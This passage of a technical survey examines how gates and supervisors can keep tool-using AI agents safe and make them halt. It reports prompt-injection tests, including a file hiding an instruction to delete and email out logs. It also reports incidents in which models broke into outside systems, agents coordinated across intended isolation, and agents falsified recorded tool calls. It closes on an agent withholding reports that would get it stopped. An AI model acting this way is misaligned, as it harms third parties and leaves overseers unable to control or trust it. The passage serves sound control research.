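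Long runs need far more calibration data. Ray's basic method divides the tolerated risk by the number of steps, so a 1% risk over 20 steps allows a miss rate of 0.05% per step, and calibrating to that rate requires at least 1,999 known violations. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division but requires a set of comparable runs.

An attacker can also undo the guarantee by changing the text the judge reads. If such changes can raise the miss rate by η per step, Ray's bound on the risk over H steps grows by Hη. For the eight judges that the fake note of approval misled, η was at least 0.2, so the bound reaches 1 within five steps and no longer limits the risk.

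An agent may try something else after a refusal, and then the best trade-off for single decisions is no longer the right target. Ray works through a model in which the agent makes at most two proposals. The first gets a high score 40% of the time and a low score otherwise. It is a violation with probability 0.8 if the score is high and 0.2 if it is low. If the gate allows it, the run ends. If the gate blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets the same score. The second proposal is a violation with probability 0.6 if the first score was high and 0.02 if it was low.

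A gate that blocks high-scoring proposals and allows all others lets a violation through in 36% of runs, mostly on the second attempt. To reduce this to 5%, a gate with a fixed threshold has to block 1.137 legitimate proposals per run on average. A gate that remembers the first score blocks only 0.551 on average, because it can treat second proposals that look identical differently, blocking those that follow a high score and allowing those that follow a low one.

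Ray then ran real agents in AgentDojo, with 949 runs per condition. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter model, far weaker than current ones.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, lenient threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, strict threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks by blocking most actions. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the strict gate blocked 85% of calls and reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant across the task groups. These results cover only two gates, and a better judge or threshold might do much better.

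This is a reason not to let a classifier decide whether *halt* is safe. The classifier could miss a violation and stop the agent in the middle of a transaction, or wrongly block *halt* and keep the agent running after the operator had asked it to stop. The bank's record of open transactions shows exactly whether halting is safe.

### What a proposal reveals about its history

Proposals are another source of information, because a gate sees each one before deciding what to do, and a learned policy's proposals depend on what has happened to it. *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) examines what happens when an engineer's model omits this dependence. The simplified model lists, for every state, all the proposals that could ever occur there, but it doesn't record which histories lead to which proposals.

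Their Theorem 1 shows that every state the simplified model certifies as safe is also safe for at least one history in the model that keeps histories. The converse can fail completely. In their example there are two safe states, 0 and 1, and the agent has a fixed history, either "left" or "right", and always proposes the action of the same name. *Left* is harmless in state 0 and fatal in state 1, and *right* is the other way round. The gate can only carry out the agent's proposal.

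An agent in state 0 with the left history is safe forever, as is an agent in state 1 with the right history. In the simplified model, either proposal may occur in either state, so disaster is possible everywhere and nothing can be certified as safe. Zhong and Zhu prove that the simplification loses nothing if and only if, for every state and proposal in the safe region, the gate has a single response that is safe for all the histories that could have led to that proposal.

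Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which seeing the proposal restores a guarantee. Suppose the bookkeeping agent's policy proposes *work* only when no transaction is open. If it proposes *work* after a stop request, the agent must be in W, so the gate can force *halt*. Without the proposal, W and T would look alike, and no single immediate response would bring the agent safely to H from both.

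This requires an assumption about the learned policy that the subset argument avoided. An executed *work* proves that the agent is in W, because the plant allows *work* only there, but a proposed *work* proves it only if the policy never proposes *work* outside W. Nobody has a model of the policy that would establish this.

The loss in Theorem 1 also depends on the gate having no harmless option. If the gate can refuse every proposal and leave the agent safely in W, it can keep the agent out of B without knowing the agent's history. The history matters when refusing is dangerous, as in a moving car, or when the agent has to reach a goal.

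### Safe stalling and verified progress

Zhong and Zhu extend the gate to more than one step by having it keep a list of every combination of state and history that is still possible, and update the list after each observation, proposal and response. With N combinations, there can be up to 2ᴺ − 1 such lists. A summary written by a language model can replace the list only if it preserves every distinction that matters for later decisions.

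Their Theorem 3 separates two guarantees. Under the first, the gate has a rule that keeps every possible run acceptable forever. Under the second, the rule also reaches a verified goal within n steps on every run, where "verified" means that every possibility still on the gate's list is a goal. If H is the goal, the supervisor that allows payments and never allows *halt* has only the first guarantee, because its runs stay acceptable but never reach H.

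Zhong and Zhu tested the difference with models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-4 families on 30 tasks, each a series of updates to stored data. Only one of two servers was valid at any moment. The gate could send an update to either server or hold it back. The first attempt at an update sometimes failed but returned the same acknowledgement as a success, and the gate was not allowed to apply any update twice. In 428 of 450 runs, the model made only proposals covered by the theory's assumptions. The table shows the results of those runs when the gate had everything it needed, and when the researchers took one thing away.

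| Gate | Rule violations | Tasks completed | Completion verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information and control | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| Doesn't know which server is valid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can use only one server | 0 | 410 | 410 |
| Cannot check whether an update worked | 0 | 410 | impossible |

All four gates have perfect safety records, but one never completed a task. These records mostly confirm that the test matches the theory, because Zhong and Zhu programmed the gate to hold back every update when it didn't know the valid server. The 22 excluded runs are more informative about learned policies. In about 5% of runs, the model proposed something outside the set that the guarantee relied on, such as repeating a finished update or declaring the task done too early.

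A case like the one in the last row arises when stopping an agent. If the gate orders *halt* and receives only an acknowledgement, the agent may have stopped, but the operator cannot be sure that its access keys no longer work. Withdrawing a key twice does no harm, unlike repeating an update, which could apply it twice. The gate can therefore repeat the order until a separate check, such as a test login with the old key, shows that the agent has lost its access.

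## Can the plant model be learned from data?

A supervisor needs a model of the bank, the server and every other tool the agent uses, but not of the learned policy. If nobody has documented how a tool behaves, an engineer may have only logs of past runs to build that model from. Logs show that the events recorded in them can happen, but controllability also depends on which uncontrollable events cannot happen, and logs don't contain that information.

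### When recorded runs are enough

Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai (2026), in *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, consider a plant whose events are known but whose states and transitions are not. The engineer has three finite sets of strings:

- runs observed in the plant;
- those observed runs, or beginnings of runs, that ended in a marked state;
- strings that the engineer knows to be impossible, such as a machine producing output before anyone has switched it on.

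A plant is consistent with these data if it can produce everything observed, marks what the engineer saw marked, and produces nothing on the impossible list. Many different plants usually fit, so Liu and colleagues look for one supervisor that works for all of them. Let K be the observed marked runs that the specification accepts. If K isn't empty, a nonblocking supervisor can achieve exactly K in every consistent plant if and only if the following holds for every string s in pre(K) and every uncontrollable event u:

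- s followed by u is in pre(K) or on the impossible list.

Unlike ordinary controllability, this condition doesn't involve the plant. Any uncontrollable event counts as possible until the engineer rules it out. If the condition holds, no uncontrollable event can take a run out of pre(K) in any plant consistent with the data. If it fails for some s and u, the plant that allows every string except the impossible ones and their continuations is consistent with the data, and in that plant u takes the run out of pre(K) after s.

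In the paper's example, a robot must reach a goal without entering a danger zone. The supervisor can disable the moves *a*, *b*, *c*, *e* and *f*, but not *d*, a disturbance that pushes the robot. In the real plant, which the engineer doesn't know, the runs *acb*, *adf* and *bcf* reach the goal, but *acd* ends in the danger zone and *ae* ends in a dead end.

Suppose the engineer has observed *ae*, *adf* and *bcf*, and the last two reached the goal. K consists of *adf* and *bcf*, which have seven prefixes, including the empty string. Appending the disturbance *d* to each gives *d*, *ad*, *bd*, *add*, *bcd*, *adfd* and *bcfd*. Of these, *ad* begins an accepted run, and the engineer has listed the other six as impossible, so the data suffice. The supervisor allows *a* or *b* at the start. After *b* it allows *c* and then *f*. After *a* it allows no move until the disturbance pushes the robot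 onward, and then it allows *f*. The robot is stuck if the disturbance never comes, even though the closed loop is nonblocking.

With other data, the method fails. Suppose the engineer has observed *acb*, *acd* and *bcf*, and wants to keep *acb* and *bcf*. The string *acd* leaves the specification, and *ad* is neither observed nor ruled out. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that shrinks K until the data suffice, much as the deletion algorithm shrinks a plant. Here it must remove every run that begins with *a*, which leaves only *bcf*.

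More logs can make the condition harder to meet, because every additional accepted run has continuations that the engineer must rule out. Logs alone are never enough, because if the impossible list is empty, adding any uncontrollable event to the longest string in pre(K) produces a string too long to be in pre(K). The condition then fails, however many runs the engineer has recorded.

For the bookkeeping agent, suppose the logs contain the runs *halt* and *begin, done, halt*. These runs have five prefixes, and any of the four uncontrollable events could follow each one, which gives 20 continuations to check. One of them, *begin, done*, is in the logs, and the engineer has to rule out the other 19. Most are easy to rule out, since a job that nobody started cannot finish. But ruling out *begin, crash* requires knowing that the bank never loses a payment, and the engineer can't learn that from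 logs in which no payment has been lost so far.

The resulting supervisor is also very restrictive. It allows the agent at most one transaction, because a run with two is a different string that nobody has observed. To allow a second, the engineer has to assume that *done* returns the agent to the state it was in before *begin*.

### One missing event

Suppose the bank occasionally loses a payment, so *crash* can also lead from T to B. A supervisor computed without this transition allows *begin*, and the run *begin, crash* can then end in B. The guarantee fails even though the gate follows its table correctly and the policy makes no error. If the bank loses one payment in 100,000, a log of 10,000 transactions has a 90% chance of containing no losses.

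An engineer cannot check every combination of transitions that might be missing from a model. The small factory that Shih and colleagues studied has six states and three events, which gives 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 possible transitions. Seven are in the model, and the other 101 can be missing in 2¹⁰¹ combinations. There can be too many combinations even if the engineer checks only realistic faults listed by a language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed 26 transitions for the factory, which gives about 67 million combinations, and the check did not finish within 24 hours.

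Checking faults one at a time would be faster but unreliable. In an example from Meira-Góes and colleagues, a controller takes a dangerous action only after one particular path, and two missing transitions, each harmless alone, combine to make that path possible. Harmless transitions cannot combine this way if the controller sees the actual state and never uses an action that is unsafe there according to the model. Such a controller has a single largest set of tolerable errors, which contains every conceivable transition except those that lead from a safe state to an unsafe one through an action the controller uses. The engineer therefore knows exactly which transitions to rule out.

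Shih and colleagues' analysis covers only safety. If the unrecorded event led from T to L instead of B, the supervisor would pass the check because the bookkeeping agent would still never enter B, but the agent could get locked in and never halt.

### Certificates from transcripts

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. The engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files, whether it has obtained confirmation, and whether it has made an irreversible call. The answers after a given transcript form the abstract state. A shield lists the tool calls allowed in each abstract state, and the logs show how often each call led to each next state. The method rests on four assumptions:

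1. The next abstract state depends only on the current one and the call, not on the rest of the transcript. This is called the Markov assumption.
2. Unsafe states are permanent.
3. The shield always allows a call named HALT, which leads to a safe final state from every state that isn't already unsafe.
4. The outcome of a call doesn't depend on which policy made it.

The engineer also has to list every next state that each call could lead to, though not how likely each one is.

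If the probabilities P were known, the highest risk of harm within t more calls would be

Vₜ(s) = max over allowed calls a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₋₁(s′),

where V is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT, and V₀ is 0 in all other states. The maximum covers every policy, including one that adapts to everything it has seen. Because the probabilities are only estimates, Baheri and Wei replace the sum with the largest value that any distribution near the logged frequencies could give. "Near" means that the absolute differences in probability add up to at most

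β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵐ − 2)R / δ ) ).

Here n is the number of logged outcomes used for that state and call, m is the number of possible next states, and R is the number of state-call pairs. If m is 1, β is zero because there is nothing to estimate. The engineer must fix n before looking at the logs. If a pair has too few records, the calculation assumes the worst of its possible next states.

The certificate then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, that every policy behind the shield has at most the calculated risk of reaching an unsafe state within T calls. A developer can replace the policy without computing a new certificate.

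Suppose the engineer treats a bookkeeping transaction as a single call that leads to either W or B, and the logs contain 10,000 transactions with no loss. With δ = 0.05 and only this one pair to estimate, β is about 0.027. The worst nearby distribution gives B half that probability, so the certified risk is about 1.4% per transaction and 13% over ten. If the engineer forgets to list B as a possible outcome, the certified risk is zero whatever the bank does, because the method only accounts for outcomes on the engineer's list.

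### The assumption that halting is safe

Baheri and Wei assume without proof that halting is safe. The original bookkeeping table violates this assumption, because T is not an unsafe state but *halt* leads from it to B. Their method depends on the assumption because it uses HALT as its fallback. A shield that allows only HALT always has a certified risk of zero, so some shield always meets the risk limit. In the experiments with language models, the gate also executes HALT after four refusals in a row. If the bookkeeping agent were in T at that point, the fallback would lose the money.

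An engineer can make the assumption true by designing the calls so that nothing is left open between them, for example by combining *begin* and *done* into a single call. Otherwise, the engineer has to treat *halt* like any other call, with B among its possible outcomes in T. The same calculation then includes the risk of halting, but a shield that meets the limit may no longer exist.

### What the experiments found

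Baheri and Wei first tested the certificate on a 7 × 7 grid with an unsafe block in the middle, where each move slipped with probability 0.16. They used 12,000 logged episodes and a risk limit of 10% over 16 steps to build a shield with a certified risk of 7.2%. They calculated from the grid's true probabilities that the real worst case was 0.9%. A policy designed to cause harm entered the block in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes. The certificate was valid but cautious, and the shield forbade about half of all state-call pairs.

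A second experiment repeated the procedure on 100 new sets of logs with 2,500 episodes each and 100 with 12,000 each. The true risk stayed below both the certificate and the 10% limit in all 200 cases.

The third used a simulated file system in which the agent had to obtain confirmation before changing production files. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A shield that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and a hostile policy then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield prevented all harm while forbidding only 4.2% of state-call pairs, because it assumed the worst possible outcome for calls with no records. A simple rule against anything seen fewer than ten times was also safe, but it forbade 80.2% of pairs.

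They then put small Qwen2.5 language models, far weaker than current ones, behind the same shield without adjusting it. Each model ran 150 episodes, 39 of which included a file with a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table shows the results at the less random of the two settings they tried.

| Model | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Successful without shield | Successful with shield |
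|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter model did better with the shield because it tended to skip the confirmation but went back for it when the shield refused an action. The seven controllers, including the scripted agent, produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. For any one controller, 150 episodes without an unsafe outcome are still compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 2%.

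Baheri and Wei also tested the Markov assumption by checking whether the next state depended on the previous state as well as the current one. They found no such dependence in the grid or the file system. When they removed the fact about confirmation from the abstract state, they found a dependence in four of the seven state-call pairs the test could check. They note that such a test can show that a chosen set of facts is inadequate but cannot prove that it is adequate.

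### When merged states behave differently

Abstract states also cause a problem for the logical theory. Suppose the bookkeeping agent's unattended job always finishes if the old records are clean and always crashes if they are damaged. If the model omits the condition of the records, it merges these two situations into W. *Detach* then leads from W to either of two states, one where only *finish* can happen and one where only *crash* can. This makes the plant nondeterministic, meaning that the same event can lead from one state to several others.

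Keiren and Reniers (2025), in *A Formal Comparison of Controllability Definitions for Deterministic and Nondeterministic Automata*, compare ten definitions of controllability. Several are equivalent when both the plant and the supervisor are deterministic, but they diverge when events can have several outcomes. Three of them show the difference:

- **Language controllability**, the definition used so far, considers only strings: an uncontrollable event that can follow a history in the plant must also be able to follow it in the closed loop.
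- **Flordal and Malik's definition** requires the event to be possible in every state the closed loop might be in after that history.
- **Partial bisimulation** matches states of the closed loop with states of the plant. Every step of the closed loop needs a matching step in the plant, and every uncontrollable step of the plant from a matched state needs one in the closed loop.

| Proposed closed loop | Language controllability | Flordal and Malik | Partial bisimulation |
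|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses nothing | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| *Detach* always leads to the job that finishes | rejects | rejects | accepts |

No gate can achieve the closed loop in the second row, because a gate can allow or refuse *detach* but cannot control how the job turns out. Partial bisimulation still accepts this closed loop, because it matches *detach* only with the harmless outcome. Flordal and Malik's definition wrongly rejects the closed loop in the first row, which a gate can achieve. After *detach*, the plant might be in the state where a crash is impossible, and the definition treats the missing crash as if a supervisor had refused it.

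An engineer therefore needs to know which definition a software tool uses. Keiren and Reniers prove that language controllability and Flordal and Malik's definition agree if the supervisor is deterministic and the engineer checks the supervisor rather than the closed loop. A gate that makes one fixed decision after each observed history can always be modeled as a deterministic supervisor. Both definitions then require the supervisor to allow for *crash* after *detach*, so it must refuse *detach* to keep the agent out of B.

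### Logs from a different policy

Merged states are especially risky when the logs come from one policy and the supervisor will face another. Suppose the old bookkeeping agent checked the records and started the job only if they were clean. Its logs contain 10,000 jobs and no crashes. The new agent doesn't check. If the abstract state omits the condition of the records, *detach* will look almost harmless in the logs, although it is certain to crash on damaged records. Baheri and Wei's test wouldn't reveal this, because the logs contain no job that started with damaged records. Suppose the engineer adds "the records have passed a check" to the abstract state. The logs contain no examples of *detach* without a check, so the calculation assumes a crash and the shield can refuse it.

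A change of policy does not invalidate Liu and colleagues' condition, because observed strings remain possible and impossible strings remain impossible as long as the tools stay the same. But their supervisor allows only runs that somebody has already observed.

A model that combines the agent with its environment is harder to reuse. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns one set of transition probabilities from an agent's recorded behavior and intervenes when the estimated chance of staying safe falls too low. In its household example, 184 recorded transitions start with the agent in the kitchen and the stove off, and 31 of them lead to a state with the stove on. This frequency depends on how often the agent chooses to cook, so a different agent would need new data. The method reduced unsafe behavior in household tasks by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks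 it completed without it. But an intervention can change what the agent does next, and Ray proved that records made without interventions cannot in general predict that change.

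## When does a proof about the model hold for the running system?

Even a correct table of events covers only a few named states, but the running system consists of files, passwords, network connections and money. The gate records the current state, such as W or T, and updates the record after each event. A proof that this record never shows B protects the company's money only as long as the record matches the state of the running system.

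### Linking real states to model states

In their Theorem 1, Gu and Zhu prove that safety carries over from the model to the running system under four assumptions. Call a real state x and a model state M linked if M describes x correctly. The assumptions are then:

- **Initial correspondence.** The real starting state is linked to the model's initial state.
- **Step simulation.** Suppose x and M are linked. If the gate executes a proposal or records an outside event as the model event t, the new real state is linked to the state that t leads to from M. If the agent only reasons, drafts text or receives a refusal, the new real state is still linked to M.
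- **Safety reflection.** If x is linked to a state that the model doesn't forbid, x is safe.
- **Complete mediation.** Every step of the real system is of one of these kinds. The agent cannot cause any consequential action unless the gate permits it. Every outside event reaches the gate from an authenticated source and matches an uncontrollable event that is possible in the current model state.

The proof is by induction on the number of real steps. Initial correspondence links the real state to the gate's record at the start. By complete mediation, every later step is an executed proposal, a recorded outside event or an internal step of the agent. The record therefore stays within the closed loop, as in the earlier argument that a subset of safe runs is safe. Step simulation keeps the real state linked to the record. A safe supervisor never lets the closed loop reach a forbidden state, so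 by safety reflection every real state is safe.

Gu and Zhu give five cases to show that none of their assumptions can be dropped. In each case, one assumption fails while the others hold, and the system can reach an unsafe state. The table adds a similar failure for the bookkeeping agent.

| What fails | Release agent | Bookkeeping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial correspondence | The model starts with an approval that no human gave | The gate starts in W, but an earlier run left a transaction open |
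| Step simulation | The gate mistakes a call that deletes the live database for one that deletes the test database | The gate mistakes a call that opens a transfer for *work* |
| Safety reflection | The forbidden states don't include a leak of passwords | B covers missing money but not an invoice paid twice |
| Complete mediation of actions | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a command line | The agent logs in to the bank through a web browser |
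| Complete mediation of events | An incident freezes releases, but nobody tells the gate | An employee opens a transfer in the agent's banking session, but nobody tells the gate |

### Who has to make the assumptions true

Initial correspondence and safety reflection require whoever writes the model to include every fact that safety depends on. For the bookkeeping agent, the gate can also request a list of open transactions from the bank before starting in W.

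Complete mediation of actions depends on how the engineer isolates the agent. Gu and Zhu recommend running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no unmediated route to the outside, and giving the tools' passwords only to a trusted broker. If the agent then finds a web browser, for example, it still doesn't have the password for the bank.

Step simulation depends on the gate's software. Gu and Zhu consider the interface, which translates the policy's text into a model event, the part most prone to error. The assumption also restricts the order in which the gate works:

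1. It must process proposals and outside events one at a time. Suppose two agents share the accounts and only one transaction may be open. If the gate checks both agents' *begin* proposals before recording either, it will permit both.
2. An action must take effect together with its entry in the record, with no outside event in between. If a stop request arrives after the gate has checked *begin* but before the bank opens the transaction, the gate is acting on a decision that is already out of date.
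3. The gate must record an outside event only after it has happened. If it records *done* when the bank accepts the order, it will permit *halt* while the money is still on its way.

### Events that match nothing in the model

A sandbox can stop the agent from acting without going through the gate, but it cannot ensure that outside events reach the gate. Gu and Zhu therefore distinguish these events by their source. The result of a tool call returns to the gate because the gate made the call. The gate also receives every human decision that takes effect, because a decision can take effect only through the gate's own authenticated interface. The source of any other event, such as an incident, has to report it to the gate.

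The operator's stop request should be a decision of the second kind. If the operator instead types "stop" into the agent's chat window, the message goes to the learned policy and may never reach the gate.

When Gu and Zhu's gate observes an event that the model doesn't allow at that point, it stops executing proposals and passes the event to a human, because its record may no longer describe the system. This would happen if the server reported *finish* while the record showed W, when no job should be running.

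This fallback prevents further actions, but it isn't a safe halt, because complete mediation has already failed and the theorem no longer guarantees that the present state is safe. The gate also can't rely on its record to decide whether to force *halt*, since a transaction may be open even if the record shows W. It should first either check with the bank or force *settle*, which is safe whether or not a transaction is open. A person still has to find out where the unexpected job came from.

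An unobserved event cannot trigger the fallback. If the job crashes and the server doesn't report it, the gate's record still shows a normal state, and the gate checks every later proposal against that record. The fallback therefore protects against events missing from the table only when they produce a signal that the gate receives.

A late report doesn't trigger it either. An incident that reaches the gate ten minutes late still matches an event that the model allows, so the gate records it as if it had just happened, and may have permitted a release during the delay. Gu and Zhu therefore require that such events reach the gate before it permits the next action, for example by having the gate check whether a freeze is in force before each release. The same applies to a stop button on a separate server, because the model allows a stop request in every state and so a late one still matches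 it.

An engineer can have the server behind the stop button send a signal every few seconds, so that the gate can treat a missing signal as a stop request. This protects against a broken connection, but it doesn't reveal events that nobody thought to have the system report.

### What halting needs in addition

Theorem 1 transfers only safety from the model to the real system. Its assumptions ensure that every real step has a matching step in the model, but they don't ensure that the real system can carry out every step in the model. For example, a system that freezes at the start satisfies all four assumptions and is safe, but it never reaches H, even though its model may have a path to H from every state.

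Suppose the gate orders *halt* in W and the command fails with an error. If the gate records H anyway, step simulation fails. If it correctly leaves the record at W, all four assumptions still hold and the money is safe, but the agent hasn't halted. Repeating the order doesn't help if the command fails every time.

To transfer the guarantee that the agent halts after a stop request, an engineer needs further conditions. Start from the set of states from which halting is inevitable, which the backward computation from H built up in rounds (W joined in round 1 and T in round 2). The following conditions, together with Gu and Zhu's four assumptions, are enough:

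- The stop request reaches the gate within a fixed time d₀, and the gate refuses all new work from then on.
- Whenever the supervisor forces an event in a model state M, the real system can carry it out from every real state linked to M, and completes it within a time d.
- Whenever the supervisor waits for an uncontrollable event such as *done*, one of the events that the model allows there really does happen within the time d.
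- In every real state linked to H, the agent has actually stopped and left nothing harmful unfinished.

If the stop request reaches the gate when the model is in a state that joined in round r, the agent halts within d₀ + r·d of the operator's command. Each step takes at most d and leads to a state that joined in an earlier round, and step simulation keeps the real state linked to the model's state. After at most r steps, the model is in H, and by the last condition the real agent has halted.

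The steps can have different limits. If the request takes at most one second to arrive, the bank at most five minutes to complete a transaction, and the halting routine at most ten seconds, the agent halts within five minutes and eleven seconds.

The condition about forced events has to hold for every linked real state, because one model state usually covers many real ones. For example, W covers times when the service that withdraws access keys is working and times when it is down. If *halt* needs that service, a test run while the service is working will succeed even though the guarantee is false. The time limit also requires that *halt* not wait for the learned policy. If the gate handles a stop request only after the model finishes writing its next proposal, the limit has to include the longest time the model can take.

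The weaker guarantee, that a path to H always remains, needs no time limits. But the real system must be able to carry out each step of some path to H from every real state linked to the model state where that step begins.

### One model event, several real steps

*Halt* is a single event in the table, but the real routine has several steps, including releasing the lock on the accounts and withdrawing the access keys. Banihashemi and colleagues set three conditions for a supervisor computed for such a coarse model to still work when each coarse action stands for a small program of detailed actions.

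First, the two levels must match in both directions. Matched situations agree on every fact in the coarse model. If a coarse action is possible, at least one complete run of its program must be possible and lead to a matching situation. If a complete run of the program is possible, the coarse action must be possible too. Gu and Zhu's theorem requires only that real steps have counterparts in the model, but halting also requires that steps in the model have real counterparts.

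Second, each detailed log must correspond to exactly one sequence of coarse actions. A complete run of one action's program therefore cannot also be a run of another's, or the beginning of one. Nor can a complete run be the beginning of a longer run of the same program, and every program must take at least one step.

Third, the supervisor must have matching control at the coarse and detailed levels. It must be able to restrict the agent to a given set of coarse actions exactly when it can enforce some set of detailed runs that carries out those actions and no others. It must also be able to stop the agent altogether at one level exactly when it can do so at the other.

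Banihashemi and colleagues give an example in which a supervisor has more control in the coarse model than in the real system. The coarse actions α and β both begin with the detailed action *a*, which the supervisor can refuse. An uncontrollable event then follows, *u₁* for α and *u₂* for β. The coarse model labels both actions controllable, so a supervisor for that model can allow α and refuse β. In the real system, the supervisor can only refuse *a*, which rules out both, or allow *a* without controlling which event follows. A bookkeeping model would have this fault if it listed "pay successfully" and "pay and lose the money" as two controllable actions, since both begin with the same call to the bank.

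If all three requirements hold, every set of coarse runs that a supervisor can enforce corresponds to an enforceable set of detailed runs, and vice versa. The maximally permissive supervisor for the coarse model is an exact summary of the one for the detailed system. An engineer can therefore compute the coarse supervisor first and work out the details one coarse action at a time, without searching through every detailed run. In the delivery example, the coarse supervisor allows one sequence of two routes and a delivery, which expands into two detailed runs.

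The requirement about stopping is the most relevant to an interruptible agent. "Stopping" means that the supervisor refuses everything and nothing else can happen, so it is possible only where no uncontrollable action can begin. The bookkeeping agent can stop in W but not in T, where the bank may still complete the transaction. If the server sometimes starts rewriting the accounts by itself while the agent is in W, and the table omits this, the agent can stop in the model but the real accounts keep changing, so the requirement fails.

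Banihashemi and colleagues treat each program as a unit and consider only runs that finish. Their theorems therefore don't cover a halting routine that fails partway through, for instance after it has released the lock but before it has withdrawn the keys. The coarse model has no state for an agent in that position. An engineer can add one, or reorder the routine so that every partial result is harmless. If no transaction is open and the gate withdraws the keys first, a later failure leaves the accounts locked, but the agent can't touch them. The framework also has no clock, so limits on delay must be established separately.

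### How the assumptions failed in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 began when a system was less isolated than its operators thought. These incidents show how the assumptions of Theorem 1 can fail in practice. They are not counterexamples to the theorem, because the companies involved were not using a supervisor computed from a plant model.

In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Initial correspondence failed because a model of a closed test environment did not match the real environment from the start. Complete mediation of actions also failed, because the AI could act on outside systems without passing any check designed for such actions.

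The error also went unobserved. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed old records in July. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. The first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but it missed a fourth from January that was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. A gate that halts on unexpected events would not have helped during those months unless somebody had connected it to a network traffic monitor.

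The learned policy could not reliably replace such a monitor. Anthropic took the tool results that Claude Mythos 5 had received during one incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Another model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic replayed that moment.

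In its July report, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. By its September report, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but it still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. This fits the theorem, which allows for a reckless policy but not for an open connection that the formal model leaves out.

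Isolation between agents can also fail. In July, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests with agents that were "meant to be fully isolated from one another". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through shared infrastructure that was not designed to keep users' activity separate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

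Both halves of complete mediation failed here. In Gu and Zhu's framework, sending a message is a controllable event that needs the gate's permission, and receiving one is an uncontrollable event that the gate must record. The gate neither permitted the agents' messages nor recorded them as messages. If it had instead recorded each message as an ordinary use of the shared infrastructure, step simulation would have failed, because the message's real effect was larger than its modeled effect.

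A supervisor that covers every action of a single agent still works when that agent communicates with others, because the subset argument holds for any policy, including one that uses other agents' advice. Communication matters when the specification depends on the agents being separate. For example, a supervisor may let each of ten bookkeeping agents pay up to €1,000 without review because ten agents acting independently are unlikely to pay the same person. If the agents can coordinate, they can pay one recipient €10,000 while each stays within its limit.

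METR also found a direct failure of step simulation. In about 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had replaced some tool calls, so the recorded command was not the one that ran. The cases it saw were small tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed larger ones. The fallback for unmatched events doesn't detect these replacements, because the model allows the false entry. To detect them, the gate would need evidence from outside the agent's environment, such as the bank's own list of transactions.

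The fourth incident in Anthropic's assessment shows why halting needs more than the four assumptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, which made its task impossible. It recognised this and tried to abort, but a configuration error in the software around the model stopped the abort command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to complete the task and broke into a third party's system. The session ended only when the model had used up its allowance of text.

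In terms of the bookkeeping example, the policy proposed *halt* and nobody refused it, but the real system could not carry it out. A table with a *halt* event in that state would have passed every nonblocking check. The text limit bounded the length of the run but had no connection to whether stopping was safe at that point.

An engineer can look for such faults in the deployed system before giving the agent any work. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have exposed the open connection sooner. It has since added monitors that stop a test or training run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. For the bookkeeping agent, the engineer would similarly try to reach the bank from inside the sandbox without using the gate, and run *halt* from each state in which the supervisor may force it, including while the services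 *halt* depends on are down. These checks can find a missing condition, but they cover only the routes and failures someone thought to try.

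## Can a learned agent influence whether it is stopped?

Every halting guarantee so far applies only after the operator requests a stop. The supervisor can't block that request, but the plant model doesn't ensure that the operator makes it. People usually press a stop button because of something they have learned, and if they learn it from the agent, the agent's actions affect whether they press it.

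### A report that never arrives

Suppose the bookkeeping agent's tools sometimes show that a supplier has received the same payment twice. Call this uncontrollable event *mismatch*. The operator would stop the agent after learning of a mismatch, but learns of it only through *report*, a message that the agent proposes and the gate sends.

| Situation while the agent is in W | Next change | Would the operator stop the agent? |
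|---|---|---|
| No double payment | *mismatch* | no |
| Double payment, operator unaware | *report* | no |
| Double payment, operator informed | *stop* | yes |

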